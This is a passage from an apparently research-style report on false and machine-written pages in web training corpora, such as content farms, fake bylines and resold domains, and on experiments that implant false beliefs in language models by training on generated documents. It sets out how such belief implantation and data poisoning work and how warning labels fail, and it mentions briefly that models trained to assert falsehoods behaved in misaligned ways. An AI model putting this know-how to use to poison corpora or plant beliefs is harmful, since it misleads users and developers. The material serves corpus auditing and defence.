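The health articles show the limits of judging pages by reading them. According to the model, someone had translated a set of Russian articles into Slovak and republished them across hundreds of apparently unrelated domains. The speaker found only one of 14 defective, about the same rate as in the random sample. The translations were fluent, and the speaker could not see the web addresses. The speaker also judged 12 of the 14 before being told to count fluent pages written to place links or advertising as unusable. The low defect rate is some evidence that the text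 was readable, but little evidence of whether the pages misrepresented their origin.

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, checked domains instead of documents. Their CLASSLA-web 2.0 collection, crawled in 2024, has 38.1 million texts in seven South Slavic languages. They inspected the domains that supplied the most texts and marked those that mainly contained machine translation, automatically generated text or badly garbled characters. In the western South Slavic corpora, problematic domains among the top 250 supplied 15 percent of all texts before the researchers removed them. In the previous version, crawled in 2021 and 2022, they supplied 1 percent.

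Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think text-generation tools probably caused the increase. But the 15 percent also includes translations and encoding faults, and they did not publish separate figures for each. For the earlier version, they inspected domains only for Slovenian and Croatian, which could explain some of the difference.

Inspecting the largest domains is practical, but what an auditor finds depends on what counts as a domain. The Slovak farm averaged only 494 documents per subdomain, so many of its subdomains might not appear on a list of the largest sites. If the auditor grouped subdomains by hosting service, the farm would be near the top. But rejecting a whole domain also discards any good pages on it.

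### Why smaller languages are more exposed

A farm of a given size makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. The 1.4 million documents that make up 5.3 percent of Slovak FineWeb2 would be about 0.015 percent of the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's deduplication.

Translation software also lets a publisher reuse one article in dozens of languages at little cost, including languages in which people publish less. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, sentences in the ten languages with the least data had versions in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data. Slovak may have more translated text than the health articles. In a separate run, a stronger model flagged 903,273 documents, or 3.4 percent of the corpus, as machine-translated Slovak versions of foreign sites, but nobody has checked that group by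 hand.

Smaller languages also get less scrutiny. FineWeb2 applies one configurable process to more than a thousand languages. Its developers could not test each language and asked users to review the filtering for the languages they knew. A defect that an English-speaking developer would quickly notice in English text can remain in a Slovak corpus until a Slovak speaker reviews it.

The two audits show that a few publishers can supply a large part of a smaller language's corpus, but not that smaller languages have more machine-written text overall. Visokay and colleagues estimated that pages without English had a lower share of such text than English-only pages, although their detectors were much less reliable outside English.

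### Documented cases of false authorship

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, was a popular technology blog that AOL closed in 2015. In 2024 its domain passed to Web Orange Limited, a Hong Kong advertising firm. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reported that year that the revived site was publishing apparently AI-generated posts under the name of Christina Warren, who had left the blog long before. The site also listed dozens of other former writers, all with AI-generated portraits. Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop* quoted a statement in which Warren said the false byline was on more than 1,500 articles.

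Many of these articles were reworded copies. MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) reports that the firm used AI to rewrite thousands of old TUAW articles from copies on archive.org, and that it had not bought the site's archive. Much of that archive was still online at Engadget, another technology site, so a training corpus could contain both an original and its rewritten version under a different name, and MinHash might well keep both.

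After Warren complained publicly, the site changed the byline to "Mary Brown". According to Michael Tsai's blog (2024), it also replaced other real names with invented ones but kept the same biographies and photos. The same article could therefore enter a corpus under a stolen name in one crawl and an invented name in the next.

WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), an investigation by The Florida Trib and the podcast Question Everything, found that the South Florida Standard's editor, "Sofia Delgado", and other supposed local journalists were invented. They had generated portraits, detailed biographies and almost no history outside the site. Much of the site's content appeared to be reworded by AI from a real outlet, Florida Politics.

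The reporters traced the site through its source code, which pointed to an online reputation firm and to similar sites in South Carolina and California. The firm's founder acknowledged responsibility and described the site as an experiment in how search engines treat unwanted results about clients. The founder said the whole network had 17 sites with more than 3,500 web addresses. After the reporters began asking questions, the operators removed the staff biographies and then took the site offline.

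Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that closed in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, left behind a well-known domain. Tactical Tech's *Investigating compromised websites* describes the site reappearing in 2023 with a mix of old content, foreign-language advertisements and commercial links. By July 2026 it was a content farm called CA Privacy Watch. In *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, Dupré (2026) found extensive plagiarism in its articles on privacy, AI and pop psychology, and at least one entirely fake writer.

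### The trade in old reputations

TUAW and the Cambridge Analytica site are part of a wider trade in abandoned domains. A domain can keep some of its search ranking after its publisher has gone, as Ars Technica noted about TUAW in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *iLounge and the Unofficial Apple Weblog Are Back*. Ars Technica also reported that Web Orange had treated another Apple blog, iLounge, the same way. The Serbian businessman Nebojša Vujinović bought the former domain of Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper that closed in 2021. VOA describes his business as buying expired domains and trying to profit from their reputation.

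Some buyers also put new names on genuine old articles. After a Minneapolis neighbourhood newspaper closed in 2020, its site kept running, with a few old articles under fictitious bylines alongside posts on bitcoin casinos, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*. Those articles could be accurate and human-written apart from the false byline.

Other operators acquire an established site's reputation without waiting for its domain to expire. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media, the owner of Space Daily, buys existing publications and fills them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Spammers have also taken over abandoned subdomains of Stanford University, NPR and the chipmaker Nvidia. 404 Media found more than 62,000 articles on the Nvidia subdomain alone,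 according to Slashdot's summary, *Abandoned Subdomains from Major Institutions Hijacked for AI-Generated Spam*.

Anyone judging a corpus therefore has to tie a domain's reputation to a date. TUAW pages captured in 2010 came from working journalists, but a list of trusted sites that includes the domain without a date would also admit the pages from 2024. A poisoner could also buy a trusted domain, although search traffic and advertising are enough to explain most of these cases.

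Such sites often inherit a reputation, but they don't have to. The South Florida Standard's operators said they were trying to build search authority from nothing and sell the site. Its founder later admitted that search engines could distinguish such sites from established newspapers.

Implausibly high output is a more useful sign because an auditor can count it. The Standard regularly published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. All the spam on the hijacked subdomains carried one byline, "Ashley". But a high count is only a reason to look further, since a news agency may publish hundreds of articles a day under a shared staff byline.

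Portraits can provide stronger evidence. Futurism investigated AdVon, a content company that supplied product reviews to Sports Illustrated and other publications. In a passage reproduced on downes.ca, Futurism reported finding one fake reviewer's portrait on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. But text extraction discards images, so an auditor would have to return to the archived page to see them. The byline may also be missing from the corpus if the extraction program removed it as boilerplate.

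Checking that an author exists will catch an invented one, such as "Sofia Delgado", but not a stolen name. In *An AI slop farm stole my identity* (Kayser-Bril, 2025), a journalist at the research organisation AlgorithmWatch describes finding a profile under their own name on an unfamiliar site. Only the journalist or the site's operators could confirm whether the journalist had any connection to the site.

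### What an estimate of false authorship would need

No published study appears to estimate what share of a training corpus comes from pages with invented authors. The Slovak and South Slavic audits did not record authorship, and the Slovak annotator worked without page addresses or other metadata.

A sound estimate would start with a random sample from the corpus, not a list of suspicious sites. For each document, researchers would recover the byline from the archived page and look for independent evidence that the person existed and wrote for that site. They would need rules for pen names, shared staff bylines and ghostwritten columns. They would also need a separate category for authors they could not verify, because many real people have almost no presence online and counting them as fake would inflate the estimate. Pages without a named author should be counted separately too, since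 leaving them out would change the denominator.

The researchers would also have to measure their error rates by including authors already known to be real or invented. They could then use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the total. If only 1 percent of bylines were fake, mistaking 1 percent of real authors for fakes would roughly double the uncorrected count. Even with perfect checks, sampling would leave considerable uncertainty, since 10 fakes among 1,000 documents would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

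Adding up known cases cannot replace such a sample, because the cases are not representative. Journalists tend to find fakes on famous sites or when a real person complains. If Common Crawl had captured all 3,500 addresses in the South Florida network in its August 2026 crawl, they would have made up less than 0.0002 percent of the pages. This figure is not an upper limit on the share of fake authors, because it leaves out networks that nobody has exposed.

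The volumes in known cases are also uncertain. Indicator puts AdVon's output at between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews. Vujinović claimed to own more than 2,000 sites, but the reporter Kate Knibbs, interviewed in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, had confirmed only a few dozen. Brown Brothers Media began deleting large amounts of content when Dupré and Christian asked about it. A later count of its live pages would therefore be too low, though a corpus built from earlier crawls could still contain the deleted ones.

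## Testing what false documents do to a model's beliefs

An assessor who finds false pages in a corpus still has to work out whether they change the model. Researchers test this by training a model on false documents, usually through continual pretraining, and comparing it with a model trained on true ones. The results depend heavily on what they measure. In one set of experiments, eight models preferred a false capital city in almost every direct test, but training on the false documents made them choose that city only 2 to 14 percentage points more often when making a decision.

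### Measuring a belief

The simplest measure compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two rival answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, give the model a question and calculate

margin = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive margin means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. If a model is asked which animal runs fastest and gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.60 and "tiger" 0.03, the margin is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.03, or about 3.0. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 would give the same margin, although that model would most likely answer with some other animal. The margin shows which of the two answers is more probable, but not how likely the model is to give either. The company-name test that Graf and colleagues use for planted comments has the same limitation.

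Answer length can also distort the comparison, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and each extra token usually lowers it. This matters little for Churina and colleagues, because few of their answers have more than one token. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) study capital cities in *Misinformation Without Triggers* and divide each sum by the number of tokens.

Researchers can also let the model answer freely and classify what it writes. This is closer to ordinary use, but the result depends on the prompt and on how answers are marked. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model on false capitals for 12 countries. When they asked for the city and accepted only a bare city name, they counted one false answer out of 12. Accepting full sentences raised the count to six, and asking for a sentence instead of a city raised it to 11.

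A model's free answers sometimes disagree with its probability scores. Across three models, Tian and Rizoiu found 16 answers that gave the false capital even though the true one scored higher, and none that gave the true capital when the false one scored higher. The evidence is limited because they did only one training run per model, but it suggests that a model can pass a probability test and still give false answers.

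A more demanding test is to give the model a decision that depends on the fact. People often ask chatbots for a briefing or a recommendation, where a false belief may do harm. Models can also act against their own explicit judgements. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put false notices in the prompts of five models. The models still carried out the harmful request for 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy.

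### Why the control must read true text

Any further training changes a model, whether or not the text is true. Tian and Rizoiu trained two copies of a model with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), one on a corpus that named Beijing as the capital of Spain and the other on the same corpus with Madrid in place of Beijing. The original model scored 77.35 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The copy trained on the false text scored 72.97 percent, and the copy trained on the true text scored 73.28 percent. The falsehood therefore accounted for about 0.3 points of the 4.38-point drop, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

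A good control corpus matches the false corpus in the number, order and wording of its documents, and differs only in whether the target statements are true. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a second truthful model from a different random starting point, because two truthful models disagree on some questions. A change in the model trained on false documents counts as an effect of those documents only if it exceeds this ordinary disagreement.

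Leaving out the control can lead to a wrong conclusion. In another test, a Llama model trained on true capitals answered all 12 direct questions correctly but gave no valid reply to any of 768 decision prompts, repeating a passage of its training text instead. The model trained on false capitals failed on 648 of the same prompts, and anyone who had tested only that model might have attributed those failures to the false capitals.

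### How the false share changes answers

Churina and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. They paired each fact with a plausible false version, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They wrote about the facts in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts, and varied the share of training examples that stated the false version.

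| False share of training examples (%) | False answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5–9 |
| 50 | 27–33 |
| 90 or 100 | More than 55, up to about 64 |

The paper's abstract gives over 55 percent for false shares of 50 to 100 percent, but the detailed results exceed 55 percent only at false shares of 90 percent and above. Some of the false answers at the 10 percent share may also be mistakes the models made before this training.

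The rate of false answers rose roughly in proportion to the share of false examples. What this shows depends on how the false examples were spread across the facts, which can't be determined from the overall share. If every fact had the same mix, one false example for every nine true ones was enough to produce some false answers. If the mix varied, with mostly false examples for some facts and mostly true ones for others, the rate would rise just because the number of facts with mostly false examples grew.

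In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu gave two small models 465 true statements and 500 false ones about the capital of each target country. The models preferred the false capital in 54.5 percent of cases. With 1,000 false statements and the same 465 true ones, they preferred the false capital every time.

These results suggest that an assessor should look at how much of the text about a particular fact is false. False claims about an obscure subject can outnumber true ones even when they make up a tiny share of the corpus, while a corpus in which 10 percent of pages are fabricated may contain almost no false statements about the capital of France. Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written therefore cannot be compared with the table above.

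In experiments by Churina and colleagues, the share of ambiguous answers typically stayed between 25 and 35 percent while false answers increased. They conclude that the false text made the models switch from correct answers to false ones instead of becoming undecided. The data fit that explanation, but "ambiguous" covered any reply that matched neither candidate answer, including malformed ones. A stable rate of such replies does not show that the models' confidence was stable. Showing that would require a separate test of calibration.

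Models' preferences often stayed level across many checkpoints (copies saved during training), then switched quickly to false answers. With entirely false text, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association remains latent until exposure passes a threshold. However, the scoring may exaggerate the jump, because a true-or-false verdict changes only when the margin crosses zero, even if the margin has been falling steadily. Someone monitoring training would get an earlier warning from the margin than from the verdict.

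Some of the models were also breaking down by then. In the first 300 steps, they could write coherent justifications for their false answers, such as an explanation that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the justifications turned into loops and fragments. Scores on a common-sense test fell severely, much further than in a control without false text. A wrong answer from such a model may reflect general damage as well as a changed belief.

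To find where false training changes a model, Churina and colleagues copied internal states from a clean model into a falsely trained one, layer by layer. This restored the preference for the true fact in up to 56.8 percent of cases, with the largest effects in the later layers. The result shows where the false training takes effect, but because the copied states came from the clean model, it does not show that the falsely trained model still held the true fact.

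### From answers to decisions

Tian and Rizoiu designed a game, Guess the Capital, to test whether a model's direct answers predict its decisions. A board shows eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one from training. Without access to the board, the model answers seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so the choice can change only if the answers change. The training text contained no examples of the game.

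The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each target country. The table shows the results for five of these models and for controls trained on true statements.

| Model | Prefers false capital in direct test (%) | Picks false card: control (%) | Picks false card: false training (%) | Picks true card: control (%) | Picks true card: false training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
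| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

In direct tests, all eight models favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time, but their choices of the false card rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Training on the false documents also led to other wrong choices, so it affected decisions more than those increases suggest. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points while its false-card choices rose by only 10.3, so most of its additional errors were choices of other cities, which an audit for the planted falsehood alone would miss.

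Part of the gap comes from the rule, which is designed to tolerate a wrong answer, but the gap was already present in the individual answers. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model leaned towards the false capital on 42.4 percent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 percent for truthful models. That is a clear shift, but far below the 100 percent in the direct test.

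A likely reason is that the direct tests resembled the training text. The models had read short sentences naming a country's capital, and the tests asked them to complete similar sentences. Another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu supports this explanation. They asked models trained on false statements 231 questions about a country's capital, such as which currency people use there. The models gave the currency or other attribute of the false city in 63 answers when the prompt told them to name the capital first, but in only one when it asked for the answer alone.

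In one case, a model given text saying that Berlin was the capital of Chile answered "Chilean peso" when asked only for Chile's currency. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". The first answer does not prove that the model was unaffected by the false claim, because it could recall Chile's currency without using the capital.

### A fact that passes the direct test

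The opposite can also happen, with a model passing the direct test and then making a false decision. For example, suppose that Paris is the true capital in the test and Berlin the false one, and that the fact has the average scores of those that passed in Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model after 500 false statements. The margin in favour of the true capital was 18.4 in the truthful control and 0.15 after false training. The formula

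preference for Berlin = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

converts the control's margin to about one in 100 million and the falsely trained model's to 46 percent. Paris is still ahead, so the fact passes, even though the model's preference has almost disappeared.

Each card in the game has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. Suppose the model gives Berlin's answer to three of the four questions on which Paris and Berlin differ, and answers everything else correctly. Its answers then differ from Berlin's pattern in one place and from Paris's in three, so the rule picks Berlin. If the four answers split evenly, Paris and Berlin tie with a third city, so false training can lead to a choice that seems unrelated to the false fact.

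Among the facts that passed the direct test, the choice changed from the true capital to the false one on 26 of 375 boards. Ordinary disagreement between truthful models would account for about three of those. Among the facts that failed, the choice changed on 37 of 450 boards. After subtracting ordinary disagreement, the rates were 6.1 and 6.6 percent, so passing the test made almost no difference. Both rates are imprecise, and the test result may have some predictive value that the experiment was too small to detect. The margins on the direct test also did not reliably predict which countries' decisions would change.

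Training on the truth afterwards does not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones and later trained the models on the true statements again. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct tests, but they picked the correct card on only 10.8 percent of boards, which is no better than guessing. Models that had received the same correction without any false training scored 88.4 percent. The corrected models rarely chose the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become nearly random.

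This collapse may be specific to a harsh design. Accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent when the false statements had been added beside the true ones, as would be more common on the web. Both results come from three runs of one small model, but they show that someone who corrects a fact should repeat the decision tests as well as the direct question.

### A story that outlasts its number

Real misinformation usually contains more than one false detail. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for a range of bushfire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts had changed both the number and the accusations.

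Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed with other text. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B according to the appendix, but Qwen3.5 according to the main text. The false passages made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. They trained one control model on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. They trained each model three times and gave it 12 prompts, such as a request for a short news brief about the fires.

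The models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. The count ranged from two to eight out of 12 answers across training runs, so the average of 42 percent is a rough estimate.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the answers. To test the effects of the wrong number and the wrong wording separately, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that changed either one or the other. Passages about "arson arrests" led to false claims of arrests in 58 percent of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the wrong number but the correct wording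 about charges led to no false claims of arrests.

The models gave the false number less often as training continued, but decisions based on their answers did not improve. Asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early on and in 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both above the true figure. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because the models gave other numbers that were also too high. The neutral control had 68 wrong outcomes and the corrected control had 48, so a small model's poor memory for numbers caused much of this error.

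### How deeply models hold implanted facts

A model might repeat a false claim when asked but abandon it under further questioning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 to believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, written as if the claim were true. They then trained the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

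The researchers measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first is whether the model applies the false fact in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven. The second is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged, and the third is whether its internal activity for the false statement resembles its activity for true ones.

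Plausible falsehoods scored well on all of these tests. One model had been trained to believe that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they actually rejected. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but it still said the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. It also defended the claim in a debate with another model. When they put the same claim in the prompt of a copy without this training, the copy rejected it as soon as they asked it to scrutinise its answer.

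Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability that the original model gave to a false fact was a fairly good predictor of how well training would implant it. Churina and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest shifts for concrete, common facts. They swapped single answers in small models, so the two findings may not conflict.

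Longer reasoning barely changed a model's belief in the false facts. Slocum and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model think critically for up to 1,200 tokens before answering, and it changed its position during its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer. The researchers point out that developers may not yet have trained models to question their own beliefs, so later models could do better.

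The internal tests were less clear. Simple detectors trained to tell true statements from false ones classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter detector, also trained on implanted facts, could still pick out most of them, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the facts it picked out. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the detector may have responded to that difference.

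Studies of this kind often combine several tests into one score. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages three, including one in which the model reads a true and a false account and picks the more likely one. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models showed much less belief in blatant falsehoods on this kind of comparison than on open questions. An average can therefore hide that a belief disappears once the model sees the alternative.

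Models used a fact more widely when the documents containing it were varied. When Slocum and colleagues replaced 40,000 varied documents with the same number of rewordings of a single text, the models answered direct questions much as before but applied the fact much less in indirect tasks. Many spun copies of one false article might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without affecting much else, though they did not test real spun pages.

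Facts placed in a prompt may become harder to distinguish from trained ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many facts, where each document begins with a tag stating its fact, so that the model would treat any new fact in such a tag as knowledge. This method came close to training on each fact separately on some tests but fell short on others, and it worked better with more training facts.

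### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Another version also listed the specific claims that were untrue. Both reduced belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The models easily recognised the labelled documents as false when asked about them directly, so they could understand the warnings but did not apply them during training.

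Slocum and colleagues found one approach that did prevent the false belief. They trained the model on sample conversations instead of documents, with an instruction telling it that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. When the instruction was removed after training, the model went back to the true answer. They suggest that it had learned to play a role. The same kind of instruction worked only partly in ordinary documents, and web pages are more like those documents than like conversations with such an instruction.

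Corpus developers should therefore not assume that a satire notice or disclaimer makes a false page harmless. Fact-checking articles are different because they usually repeat the correct account and argue against the false one. These documents had a warning at the top, but the rest of the text was written as if the claim were true.

How a model learns to assert a falsehood may also affect its wider behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares training that instructs a model to assert a false fact with training on text that describes a world where the fact is true. All the resulting models asserted the falsehood, but some still favoured the truth more strongly than others, by a measure like the margin above. Those that favoured it most were also the most misaligned, meaning that their behaviour departed most from what developers intend. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to measure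 how strongly a model still favours the truth, even when all its answers are false.

### What changes in a real web corpus

All of these experiments used far more concentrated text than a web corpus would contain. Churina and colleagues used a corpus that contained only text about the test facts, and their settings imply about 48,000 examples, or more than 900 per fact. For the two smallest models that Tian and Rizoiu tested, false statements made up about 35 percent of the training tokens at the higher exposure. The bushfire study was less extreme, but its 1.76 percent was still all about a single story.

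Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs typically emerged when models were trained on a concentrated batch of 2,000 to 10,000 false documents. That range may not hold if the same documents are scattered among billions of others, including true pages on the subject. Models trained without ordinary web text also brought up the false fact in unrelated conversations, which makes them easier to detect than a model with more diluted training might be.

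Most of the models were small by current standards. Churina and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Tian and Rizoiu mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion. Larger models are not clearly more resistant to false documents. Slocum and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones held implanted facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones. In the capital game, larger Qwen2.5 models made fewer false choices, but Gemma-2-9B made more of them than models a third of its size.

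Continual pretraining also differs from training from scratch in that the model has already learned the true fact when it sees the false version. Text seen late in training may have an unusually strong influence, which would make these experiments overstate the effect of false pages in a full pretraining run. But the false text also has to change an established belief, whereas a model trained from scratch would see both versions while still learning the subject. The experiments could therefore understate the effect for facts with little true text to learn from.

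Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a falsehood. The number 183 mostly disappeared from the bushfire answers as training went on. But in one of the capital experiments, Tian and Rizoiu trained the models further on geography text that left out the affected countries, and answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The falsehoods faded only when the new text contradicted them, so a developer who stops collecting false pages cannot rely on later training to remove the falsehoods a model has already learned.

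## Testing whether models discount unreliable sources and false authors

A careful reader gives less weight to a claim from an unreliable source. If models did the same during training, a false page on a known content farm would do less harm than a false article in a respected newspaper, and a forged byline could do more harm than an anonymous post. In small experiments, models have learned which of two labels marked accurate statements, and then learned new statements with that label more readily. Nobody appears to have shown this effect with ordinary web pages and real or invented authors.

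### How a model might recognise a truthful author

Web text contradicts itself, so a model has to favour some claims over others. It might repeat whichever claim is most frequent. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes another explanation, the persona hypothesis. On this hypothesis, sources that are usually right tend to share features, such as formal prose and agreement on certain facts, and these features make up a truthful "persona". The model infers from the text so far which kind of source it is continuing, then predicts what such a source would write next.

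Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be true. After the model had read the full question but before it had written any of the answer, the probe reached an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65 percent. That is better than guessing, but Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

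They also tested whether truthfulness carries over between unrelated facts. Training Alpaca on true answers to 80 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA raised its share of truthful answers to the rest from 32 to 58 percent, as judged by people. Training on false answers reduced it to 7 percent. The model had clearly learned something general, though part of it may have been a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, a change within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31 percent.

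Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic so that they could control what the training text contained. Each of four symbols had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5 in a true equation and 1 in a false one. Every equation began with the name of its source. In one dataset, each main source was either usually right about all four symbols or usually wrong about all of them. In the other, each was usually right about only two.

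Both datasets also included a source that was right about three symbols and never used the fourth. When the researchers asked for that source's equations with the fourth symbol, the model trained on the first dataset favoured the true answer, while the model trained on the second favoured the false one, apparently because the most similar source in its training data was wrong about that symbol. So truthfulness carried over to the new symbol only when the reliable sources in the training data were right about every symbol.

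The model trained on the first dataset also seemed to compute both answers. Probes recovered the true and the false answer far more accurately than an unrelated one, whichever source the equation named. A model that gives a false answer may therefore still be able to give the true one when the text appears to have a different author. But a web page may not start with a name, in which case a model would have to infer the author from the text.

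If models recognise reliable sources by shared features, they could give a fabricated page that copies those features the same weight as a genuine one. This is an inference, because Joshi and colleagues did not train models on imitations. Some of the features are easy to copy. A chatbot can write formal prose on any subject, and an operator can surround a few false claims with accurate material, much as the International Burke Institute published its index alongside copied scholarship. Widespread imitation might also lead models to give genuine pages less weight, because a formal style would no longer be a sign of accuracy.

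### Learning from a source's record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, each standing for a source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and those from the second never did.

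The model then read new definitions from both sources, without questions or answers. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, it did better on those that the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions. Because the strings marking the sources were random, the model could only have learned which source was reliable from the earlier training.

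The model favored the reliable source even when that source was sometimes wrong. In one variation, the reliable source was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95 percent of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones. If web training works the same way, a respected site's reputation could make models more likely to learn its occasional falsehoods, including any published after the domain has changed hands.

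When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from a source it had never seen than on those from the proven reliable source, which is harder to explain. At face value, the model discounted the source with a bad record but not the new one, which would benefit a new site with invented staff. The result may not be robust, since the model did better on the reliable source's definitions when the researchers combined both stages of training.

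*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference in GPT-3. Two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of them, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews (%) | Model gave TechNews's description (%) |
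|---|---|
| 50 | 60 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 100 | 98 |

The model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it would behave like the chatbot described by the more reliable outlet, but those early results were inconclusive. The preference for the more reliable source might therefore not extend to the model's behavior.

In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the results as evidence that the model infers a source is reliable because that would explain the other text. Fabricated sites that repeat one another's false claims could therefore look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar risk from conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings that seem to have consistent support.

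The experiments used only toy datasets. The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, so it may matter more in current models. It weakened when the model processed more examples in each training step, but overall performance also fell. It is unknown whether the effect appears in full pretraining.

### Adding source labels during pretraining

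Later work has tested source labels on real web text, mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They did this for the first 90 percent of training and used unlabelled pages for the rest, so that the model would also work without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of one trained on 240 billion unlabelled tokens.

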